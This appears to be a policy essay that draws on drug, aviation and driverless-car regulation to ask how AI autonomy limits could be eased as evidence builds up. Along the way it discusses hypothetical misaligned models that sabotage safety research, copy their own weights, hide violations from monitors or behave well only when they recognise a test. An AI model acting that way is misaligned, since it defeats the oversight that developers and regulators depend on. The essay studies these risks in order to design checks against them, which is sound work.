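Regulators can also revoke an ETOPS approval. The 1985 circular told FAA offices to withdraw an airline's permission if reliability fell and the airline did not fix the problem. In 2007, the FAA promised not to do this solely because of a high shutdown rate, since a small fleet can exceed the limit by bad luck. Ten twin-engine airliners that each fly ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so one shutdown in a year gives them a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours. The airline must still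 investigate and correct the cause. If the shutdowns continue and share a cause in how the airline operates, the FAA can shorten its permitted distance or revoke the approval.

An AI regulator could take similar steps, first investigating and then restoring the full duties if the developer could not fix the problem. Like the select-agent condition on restored strains, this would work best for a model that stays under its developer's control. Permission to publish a model's weights should depend on evidence available beforehand, because nobody could recall the copies if violations rose later.

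## How do drug regulators loosen restrictions as evidence builds up?

Airlines could fly twin-engine aircraft on short routes while they built up a record for longer ones, but American law bars a drug company from selling a new drug at all until trials show that the benefits outweigh the risks. After approval, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can loosen other restrictions, and it has done so on quite different kinds of evidence. It reduced blood tests for patients on the antipsychotic clozapine because the main danger comes early in treatment. It dropped its most prominent warning about the stop-smoking drug varenicline after a trial of more than 8,000 people tested for the harm described in the warning.

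In both cases the FDA wanted more evidence than widespread use without obvious problems. About 20 million Americans had used the painkiller rofecoxib before a controlled trial established that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

### A ban that evidence lifts

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, recounts the two disasters that led to the default ban. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress began requiring trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

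Companies usually test a new drug on people in three phases:

- **Phase 1** typically involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and looks for basic toxicity and a tolerable dose.
- **Phase 2** involves up to several hundred patients and looks for signs that the drug works, along with common side effects.
- **Phase 3** usually involves about 300 to 3,000 patients and compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

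Regulators therefore loosen the limit on exposure in steps, and each step depends on results from the one before. But even a trial of 3,000 people that finds no safety problems can't rule out a side effect that affects one user in several thousand. After approval, the FDA can still order more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

### Clozapine and the timing of the danger

Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that other drugs fail to control. In the trial behind its approval, 30% of such patients responded to clozapine within six weeks, compared with 4% on an older antipsychotic. But clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, a very low count of the white blood cells that fight bacteria, which can lead to fatal infections.

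FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, describes how the rules for clozapine changed. When the drug was approved in 1989, an estimated 1.3% of patients would develop severe neutropenia in their first year. Of the 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986, 35% had been fatal. The FDA therefore required weekly blood tests throughout treatment, and patients could not get more of the drug without one.

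By 1997 the manufacturer, Novartis, had data on 96,821 American patients. The rates below are per 1,000 person-years, where one person-year is one patient taking the drug for a year.

| Time since starting clozapine | Cases of severe neutropenia per 1,000 person-years | US test schedule since 2005, if results stay normal |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 months | 8.6, with a peak of 29.1 in months 2 to 3 | Weekly |
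| 6 months to 2 years | 0.7 | Every two weeks until the end of year one, then about monthly |
| 2 to 3.5 years | 0.4 | About monthly |
| 3.5 to 5.5 years | 0.2 | About monthly |

At these rates, weekly testing would find about one case per 6,000 tests in the first six months and about one per 260,000 after three and a half years. The later tests still had some value, because the risk remained dozens of times higher than in the general population. In 1997, the FDA's advisers recommended making testing optional after the first year. The agency instead cut testing to once every two weeks after six months, and didn't allow monthly tests until 2005.

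A patient's own normal results justify only part of this easing. The rest of the justification comes from data on nearly 100,000 other patients, which show that most cases occur in the first six months. If the risk were constant or grew with time, six months of normal blood tests would be weak grounds for testing less.

The easing is also reversible. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2025), the current label for one brand of clozapine, calls for three tests a week when a patient's neutrophil count is mildly low, until it recovers. If the count is moderately low, treatment is paused and the patient is tested daily. A patient who stops taking the drug for 30 days or more returns to the weekly testing schedule for new patients.

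European regulators have loosened testing further on the same kind of evidence. AIFA's *Clozapine* (2025), a letter to health professionals published by the Italian medicines agency, sets out weekly tests for 18 weeks and then monthly tests until the end of the first year. Patients with no history of neutropenia then have a test every 12 weeks in the second year and once a year after that. In the fifth year of treatment, such a patient has one test under the European schedule, compared with about 12 under the current American schedule and 52 under the original American rule.

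The letter cites a study of 15,973 new patients in Australia and New Zealand. Neutropenia serious enough to end treatment peaked in the ninth week, at 0.128% of patients a week, and had fallen to 0.001% by the end of the second year. The EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, also used a study of new patients in five EU countries, which found that cases were rare and usually came early. Most patients in Europe whose neutrophil count falls far enough must still stop taking clozapine for good, whereas American doctors may restart it even after severe neutropenia if they think the benefits outweigh the risks.

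Nobody has a comparable curve for AI misalignment. Developers could record when confirmed violations occur after a model's release, and if nearly all of them came in the first few weeks, they could reasonably check for that kind of violation less often afterward. But unlike a drop in white blood cells, misaligned behavior could depend on opportunity. A model with harmful aims might behave well until somebody gave it valuable access, in which case the danger would depend on its access rather than the time since its release. Restarting the monitoring schedule whenever a model gets important new permissions would help address this.

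### Why the US ended its clozapine programme

In June 2025, the FDA ended the programme that made patients' supply of clozapine depend on blood tests. Doctors no longer have to report the results, and pharmacists no longer have to check them before dispensing the drug. The FDA (2025) still describes severe neutropenia from clozapine as potentially fatal and still recommends the same tests.

One reason was that the programme kept patients from a drug they needed. About 148,000 Americans received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, while between 814,000 and 1.2 million probably had the kind of schizophrenia it treats. The programme's paperwork was only one cause of that gap, because clozapine has other dangerous side effects and many doctors are uncomfortable prescribing it.

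The programme had also never worked properly in its final form. In 2015, the FDA merged six programmes into one, and technical failures interrupted some patients' treatment. The manufacturers estimated in 2016 that 52% of patients would go without clozapine if the system required a current test result. Some of those patients had probably been tested, but nobody had entered the result. The FDA chose not to enforce parts of its rules, and still wasn't fully enforcing them nine years later.

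This created an accidental experiment. In two sets of studies based largely on insurance records, new patients had a median of 2.1 and 3.1 tests a month in their first six months, when they should have had about four. The researchers nevertheless found very few deaths or hospital stays. That is decent evidence that strict enforcement added little, but weak evidence about what would happen without testing, because most doctors kept testing.

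Sarpatwari, Mahesri and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of neutropenia-related hospitalisation among clozapine initiators*, compared 16,873 new clozapine patients with the same number starting another antipsychotic. In the first six months, 12 of the clozapine patients were hospitalised for neutropenia, a rate about 12 times that of the other group. With so few cases, the true ratio could plausibly be below 2 or above 90. The drug is still dangerous, though any one patient's chance of this outcome is small.

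The FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that reporting and checking test results were unnecessary, according to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024). The dissenter thought a simpler version could have a role in the first 18 weeks. That would fit the timing of the danger better than removing the requirements completely, but the first months are also when paperwork is most likely to deter a doctor from prescribing the drug at all.

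An AI regulator could similarly stop requiring proof of monitoring while still expecting developers to monitor. The FDA could do this because blood testing had become a normal part of psychiatric practice, and psychiatrists gain little by skipping a test. AI developers have a stronger reason to let monitoring lapse, because monitoring less saves computing power.

### Varenicline and a trial aimed at the feared harm

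Varenicline, sold as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. After it went on sale in 2006, the FDA received reports of hostility, depression and suicidal behaviour among people taking it. In 2009 the agency required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, and told the manufacturer to run a large trial of these effects.

Reassuring evidence came before that trial. The FDA (2015) reviewed four studies of medical records, each covering 10,000 to 30,000 varenicline users, and a pooled analysis of 18 trials with 8,521 patients. None showed an increase in psychiatric harm. One of the studies found similar suicide rates among people who took varenicline (2 of 31,260) and people who used nicotine replacement (6 of 81,545).

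The FDA kept the warning anyway. Doctors had heard about the reports and may have given varenicline mostly to patients who seemed mentally well. The varenicline users in the suicide study did have fewer conditions that put them at risk, so the drug could have looked safe because of who was taking it. The studies of medical records also left out some of the effects patients had reported. In October 2014, 11 of the FDA's 18 advisers had already voted to keep the warning until the trial was finished, according to MDedge's *FDA Panel Supports Retaining Chantix Boxed Warning for Now*.

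The same bias could affect an AI model's record. If companies keep a model away from tasks where they think it might misbehave, it will have few incidents partly because of that caution.

The trial, known as EAGLES, avoided the problem by assigning treatments at random. *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers* (Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues, 2016) reports on 8,144 smokers at 140 centres in 16 countries, about half of whom had a history of psychiatric illness. Each person received varenicline, bupropion, nicotine patches or a placebo for 12 weeks and was then observed for another 12. Neither the smokers nor the researchers knew who was getting which treatment.

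The researchers also decided in advance what would count as harm. Their main measure combined 16 types of psychiatric event, covering 261 medical terms, according to a later analysis, *Medication-assisted quit rates in participants with smoking-related diseases in EAGLES*.

| Group | Moderate or severe events on varenicline | On placebo | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
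| No psychiatric history | 1.3% | 2.4% | −1.28 points (−2.40 to −0.15) |
| Psychiatric history | 6.5% | 4.9% | +1.59 points (−0.42 to +3.59) |

Among people with a history of mental illness, 67 of the 1,026 who took the drug had psychiatric events, compared with 50 of the 1,015 on placebo. Without the placebo group, the 67 events might have looked like proof of harm, but some people become agitated or depressed when they give up smoking, whatever they take. Evaluators of AI models need a similar comparison, because some apparent sabotage will be ordinary error. They could compare how often a model damages its work when doing so would help it escape oversight with how often it does the same damage when there is nothing to gain.

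EAGLES did not prove that varenicline was harmless. In the psychiatric group, the result was compatible with no effect and with an increase of up to about 3.6 percentage points. The researchers admitted only patients whose illness was stable and who did not seem at high risk of suicide. The drugs' manufacturers, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, paid for the trial and employed some of its authors, although the FDA had requested the trial and advised on its design.

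Advisers disagreed about whether this was enough to remove the boxed warning. Ten of the 19 voted to remove it, 4 to modify it and 5 to keep it (The Hospitalist). The FDA (2016) removed it but kept a less prominent warning. It reasoned that most of the psychiatric events had not led to serious consequences such as hospital stays, and that varenicline clearly helped people stop smoking. Among people without a psychiatric history, 38% of those taking varenicline abstained in the last four weeks of treatment, compared with 14% on placebo.

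This reasoning transfers only partly to autonomy triggers. A regulator can accept some uncertainty about a side effect that is usually temporary and harms one patient at a time, but it would need much tighter limits on the chance that a model attempts catastrophic sabotage.

### Rofecoxib and the weakness of quiet use

The FDA approved rofecoxib, sold by Merck as Vioxx, in 1999. It was meant to relieve arthritis pain with less damage to the stomach than older painkillers. In 2000, a trial called VIGOR compared it with one of those painkillers, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. Heart attacks were roughly four times as common in the rofecoxib group.

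Merck suggested that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, not that rofecoxib had caused them. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not settle the question, and doctors went on prescribing rofecoxib. A trial of whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel settled it in 2004. Of the 1,287 patients who took the drug, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug that September. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

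As with cancer among factory workers, harm on that scale was hard to see in everyday use, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis. Severe neutropenia, by contrast, is so rare in the general population that a few cases are enough to raise suspicion. Sabotage by an AI model could resemble either kind of harm. An attempt to copy its own weights to an outside server would stand out, but a subtle flaw planted in a safety experiment would look like the mistakes that researchers make every day. Months of use without a known incident are therefore much better evidence that a model doesn't try to copy its weights than that it doesn't plant subtle flaws.

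Rofecoxib was an extreme case, but regulators often learn about serious risks after approval. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological treatments. For 71 (32%), the FDA later added a boxed warning or issued a safety alert, or the product left the market for safety reasons. Only three products left the market. The first such event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

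These numbers partly reflect continued safety monitoring after approval, and a new warning doesn't mean that approval was a mistake. But an important risk can go undetected for years, even after trials in thousands of people. Many AI models would be obsolete within 4.2 years.

### Could regulators approve AI models this way?

Several writers have proposed an FDA-style system for AI, including Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute in *Safe Before Sale* (2023). *Certified Safe* has a detailed plan for staged approval, drawn mainly from how the FAA certifies aircraft. The plan would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

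- Before training, the developer would describe the model, predict its capabilities, put agreed security measures in place and get permission to begin.
- During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one.
- After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results.
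- On approval, the regulator would set conditions for the model's use and for continuing safety work.

In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter examines whether AI would suit approval regulation, which combines mandatory experiments with a regulator's power to veto the product. He developed the argument with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Approval regulation gives drug companies a strong reason to behave well, because they earn most from their newest products and will need the regulator's approval again. AI developers, who release new models every few months, would have a similar reason. But Carpenter thinks AI fits the system badly in several ways.

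A drug stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, whereas developers keep changing their AI models, so it is unclear what a regulator would be approving. The regulator could approve one specified configuration and require a new application after any substantial change, as with aircraft and their engines. Someone would still have to define "substantial", a problem that also arises with medical devices that reach the market by comparison with earlier ones.

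Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. For example, they expect some drugs to damage the liver, and they have good ways of measuring that damage. With advanced AI, nobody can list all the possible harms or assign them reliable probabilities. Carpenter responds that imagining scenarios may matter at least as much as estimating how likely they are, partly because people tend to assume that the worst disaster they have seen is the worst possible. *Certified Safe* would turn scenarios into specific requirements, but its main unsolved problems include writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments for each item. EAGLES was so informative because doctors already knew which harm they feared. Approval could work in the same way for known types of sabotage, but it would offer less assurance about types that nobody had thought to test.

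Another difference is that a dangerous drug mostly hurts the people who take it, and the regulator can withdraw it, while a dangerous AI model could hurt people who never used it, possibly before anyone had time to react. This is a reason to do more of the checking early, as *Certified Safe* proposes, and to rely less on corrections after release.

Enforcement would be harder too. A drug company gains little from secretly using an unapproved drug on its own staff, but an AI developer could gain a great deal from using an unapproved model to write code or do research. Autonomy triggers are largely about such internal use. *Certified Safe* recommends better tracking of computing power and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It also argues that only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and Carpenter agrees that approval is more feasible with fewer producers. This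 argument weakens as training methods improve, because models trained below the computing-power threshold could become dangerous enough to need approval.

Critics also worry that requiring approval would slow useful innovation. Carpenter replies that governments could try parts of the system without creating a new agency, and that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. Mandatory experiments would also produce information that benefits everyone. The clozapine programme is a reason for caution about relying on reversal, since it was malfunctioning by late 2015 but lasted until 2025.

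These proposals focus on what a developer must do before release. The varenicline case suggests how a regulator could also plan to ease requirements later. The FDA ordered the trial when it imposed the warning, so the company knew what kind of evidence might get the warning removed. When a model crosses an autonomy trigger, a regulator could likewise impose the duty and specify the study that might justify easing it, including the harms to test for and the largest risk it would accept. Each decision would still need its own evidence. According to Pink Sheet's *Removing Pfizer's Chantix Boxed Warning A One-Off, Committee Says*, the FDA's advisers worried about setting a precedent even as they recommended removing the warning.

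## How much trouble-free experience proves that a system is safe?

If 3,000 patients take a new drug and none has a particular side effect, the drug could still cause that effect in one patient in 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to aircraft software, driverless cars and AI models. On its own, a record without failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below three divided by the number of trials. That may be reassuring for a system that few people use, but if people run an AI model ten million times a day, a million runs without a failure are compatible with 30 failures a day.

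Engineers can support stronger claims by combining a track record with other evidence, and regulators can let a system do more in stages as its record grows. Driverless cars are the nearest existing case of regulators expanding an AI system's permissions this way. Waymo's record is now long enough to show that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Its rival Cruise lost its permits in 2023 after giving regulators an incomplete account of a crash.

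### The rule of three

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, and the result of one run has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single run is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* runs in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

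When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives the rule of three:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The bound is 1% after 300 clean alignment tests and 3 in a million after a million clean agent runs. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the record alone cannot show that. The table gives the number of failures each bound still permits at two illustrative volumes of use.

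| Clean record | 95% upper bound | Failures permitted at 10,000 runs a day | Failures permitted at 10 million runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 runs | 1 in 100 | 100 a day | 100,000 a day |
| 1 million runs | 3 in a million | 1 every 33 days | 30 a day |
| 1 billion runs | 3 in a billion | 1 every 91 years | 1 every 33 days |

One failure in the million runs would raise the bound to about 4.7 in a million. Whether 30 failures a day are tolerable depends on what counts as a failure. A company could tolerate 30 cases of a model using a password without permission, but not 30 serious attempts at sabotage.

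A developer needs about three years of failure-free use at the same volume to rule out a rate of more than one failure a year. Heavier use does not shorten this period, because it adds opportunities for failure as quickly as it adds evidence.

A developer can learn more from the same number of tests by focusing on the situations in which misbehaviour is most likely. Suppose a model gets a real chance to sabotage something in only one of every 10,000 ordinary runs, and all 300 tests recreate such chances. The 1% bound then applies to each chance, not to each run, so at the higher volume it is consistent with at most about 10 failures a day instead of 100,000. But this works only if the developer knows which situations are dangerous and can recreate them realistically.

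### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Aviation has long had much stricter targets. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that each critical system on an airliner have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini do not consider this excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

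The rule of three requires three billion failure-free hours to show that a system meets this target. That is about 340,000 years for one computer, or 34 years for 10,000 computers running at once.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking how long a system will keep working. For an observer with no other knowledge of the system, the chance that it will run for *t* more hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

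$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure, then, has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To have a 50% chance of running another billion hours without failure, it would need to have already run a billion without failure.

Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system that engineers repaired after every failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that show up often get fixed first, which leaves the rare ones. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired system. AI developers who retrain a model after each bad result face the same problem.

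How much redundancy improves a system's reliability depends on whether its parts fail independently. In one form of redundancy, three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system uses the majority result. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give an example in which each version fails once in a million executions and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they tend to fail together, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

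Testing cannot easily show whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, the real rate of simultaneous failures is hundreds of times higher than independence would predict, yet a century of testing would probably not produce one. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every programmer, so separate teams tend to fail on the same ones.

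Designers therefore rely on analysis as well as testing. They keep the part that prevents disaster small and separate, so that people can check its logic directly. *Design for Validation*, a paper on flight-critical computers, recommends designs whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. British nuclear guidelines went further and limited how reliable plant designers could assume safety-critical software to be. However good the evidence, designers could not assume that it would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they needed separate protection to meet a stricter target. An AI regulator could similarly limit how much safety a developer can claim on the basis of a model's good behaviour.

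Time is less of an obstacle for AI developers. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive system. A million copies of an AI model would accumulate three billion hours in about four months, though many of those hours would be too similar to count as separate trials.

### Expanding in steps

Aircraft makers sell a new type of aircraft long before it has flown a billion hours. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights, while a new type might make about 1,000 test flights before certification. Those tests cannot support a prediction of safe operation over the type's whole life. Combined with strong evidence from design and analysis, they may support one for the first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying. If those months pass without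 a failure, the longer record supports flying a larger fleet for the next six.

This approach limits how many people are exposed while the evidence is weak, but the evidence still comes from real use, so the approach is suitable only when society can absorb and correct the failures.

### Combining a record with prior evidence

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure calculation to driverless cars. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

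These figures leave out everything engineers know about a car before it drives a mile. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, because it starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. But a full calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify that much detail, so some of it has to be invented, and the invented parts can determine the answer if the record contains no failures.

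Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. An assessor makes one limited claim, such as being 90% confident that the car meets its design goal. The method then considers every set of beliefs consistent with the claim and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extend the method to driverless cars. When there have been no failures, the worst case is that the car either just meets its goal or falls just short of the limit the assessor wants to demonstrate. The odds that it is within the limit are then approximately

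$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\times e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}$$

where *θ* is the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the goal *ε*, *p* is the limit to demonstrate, and *n* is the number of clean miles.

Zhao and colleagues set *p* at the human death rate and *ε* at one hundredth of it. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the system meets the goal has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts out 10% confident has odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles, far more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

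A single death greatly increases the mileage needed. For a stricter limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the confident assessor would need about 190 million miles with no deaths but 3.9 billion with one. This is because, in the worst case, most of the assessor's prior confidence was in the car being nearly perfect, and a death is strong evidence that it is not.

The method would work the same way for an AI model. Suppose a developer's goal is one serious violation per ten million runs, and it wants to show that the rate is below one per million:

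| Prior confidence that the model meets the goal | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 10% | 5.7 million |

No number of clean runs would support a claim stricter than the goal itself, because the developer offered no reason to believe one.

A dispute over easing restrictions would then be largely about the prior confidence, because raising it from 10% to 90% cuts the required record by a factor of seven. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The AI equivalent would be a hard limit on a model's access. Nobody can yet verify a model's aims that way, so I would be wary of a developer that claimed 90% confidence in its model's alignment before counting any runs.

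### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo (2026) published its latest safety figures in September. By the end of June, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The comparison with people covers five urban areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
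| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo calculates human crash rates from police crash reports and mileage data for the areas where it operates, excluding motorways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate because the US road safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, so the human rates for those crashes are probably too low. Waymo's own figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

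An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 over about 50 million miles (TechSpot, 2026). Hughes (2026) is more sceptical and notes that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

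The evidence on injuries is strong, because human drivers would have had more than 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison. Even a record this long is therefore most informative about common, moderate harms. An AI model's record would likewise contain plenty of evidence about small violations and almost none about catastrophes.

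### California's permits and the Cruise crash

California let companies put self-driving cars on the road without first proving that they were safer than human drivers. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. A company can therefore build a record under one permit and use it to apply for the next.

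In August 2023, the commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said it saw video only up to the car's first stop and learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play all of it but had connection problems, and that they never mentioned the dragging aloud. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented safety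 information. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business soon afterwards.

The staged permits let the DMV respond quickly without imposing a total ban. But officials got their first account of the crash from the company whose permits were at stake. They learned the rest because the crash happened on a public street and involved an injured person, emergency crews and another agency.

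If an AI model sabotages a research project inside its developer's systems, there may be no witnesses outside the company. The developer holds the logs, decides which events count as violations and writes the report. A regulator could check that report by drawing its own random sample of the raw logs.

### Assumptions that AI agents strain

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but AI tests often aren't independent because developers run many variations of the same task. *AgentS4D* (2026), a set of risk tests for AI agents, builds its cases from 76 source tasks. To estimate the uncertainty in its results, it resamples whole tasks, keeping together all the cases derived from each one. If every run of a task went the same way, 76 clean tasks would give an upper bound of about 4% on the failure rate, however many runs they included. A million clean runs covering only 1,000 distinct tasks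 could be equivalent to as few as 1,000 independent trials, which could not rule out 30,000 failures a day at ten million runs a day.

Researchers can partly account for tests that may be related. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) does this with conservative Bayesian inference. But copies of a model have the same weights, so an unusual trigger, such as a particular date or instruction, could make them all misbehave at once after a long clean record.

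The calculation also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini stressed in an exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Zhao and colleagues show how much more testing a car can need when assessors doubt this assumption. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and moves to another. If assessors are certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more clean miles, and if they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million more.

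A longer record in an old setting does not always remove doubt about safety in a new one. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle has completed 200 clean scenarios in a new setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises confidence only from 84% to 90%, and each further addition helps less. AI agents' settings change constantly as users connect new tools and give them new kinds of work.

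A clean record also proves less if some failures go unnoticed. If a monitor catches only a tenth of a model's violations, the upper bound on its violation rate after a million apparently clean runs rises from 3 in a million to 30 in a million. A catch rate measured with planted violations may also overstate how often the monitor catches violations that a capable model is trying to hide.

Even when people notice failures, coarse records of them can mislead. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a car's safety monitor, which can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger. They find that counting failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to be cautious. They also point out that a safe outcome after the monitor brakes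 does not prove that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. An AI developer has the same difficulty when a monitor blocks a model's action before anyone can see whether the action would have done harm.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the system behaves the same whether or not it is observed. If a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it, a clean test record puts an upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in tests but not in real use.

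## Can good behaviour be trusted when a system may know it is being tested?

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect a laboratory emissions test. The cars stayed within the legal limits in the laboratory, but on the road some emitted nitrogen oxide, which damages the lungs, at up to 40 times the level American law allowed. Regulators had years of clean results, but those results showed only how the cars ran during tests.

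An AI model may also recognise a test, even if nobody designed it to. Passing is strong evidence of good behaviour only if a misaligned model would probably have failed, and that is harder to show as models become more capable. In 2026, models from several companies broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of anything so serious. However, its investigators found recklessness and biased reasoning in its models, not hidden aims.

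### How road tests caught Volkswagen

Regulators used to test cars by running them on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software checked signs such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. When these matched a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on.

In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit, so the roads and the equipment could not explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

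Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator then ran its own tests and found the update had done little. The regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels without an explanation. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015.

The EU was already developing road tests, and it made them compulsory alongside the laboratory test for new types of car in 2017 and for all new cars in 2019. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel with a limit of 80. The EU later cut the multiplier to 1.43. Since 2020, national authorities have also had to check cars already on the market, and the European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

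Road tests exposed Volkswagen's cheating because its software was written to detect laboratory conditions. An AI model can use anything in its input to recognise a test, including the wording of a request or a company that seems invented. Investigators could also find the software that Volkswagen's engineers had written, but nobody can yet reliably tell from a model's weights whether it would behave differently outside a test.

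### What is a clean result worth?

Suppose that 500 of every 10,000 AI models have a hidden misalignment. The other 9,500 are aligned, and 95% of them, or 9,025, pass a test. The rest fail because they make mistakes that look like misconduct. How strongly a pass indicates that a model is aligned depends on how many of the 500 misaligned models also pass.

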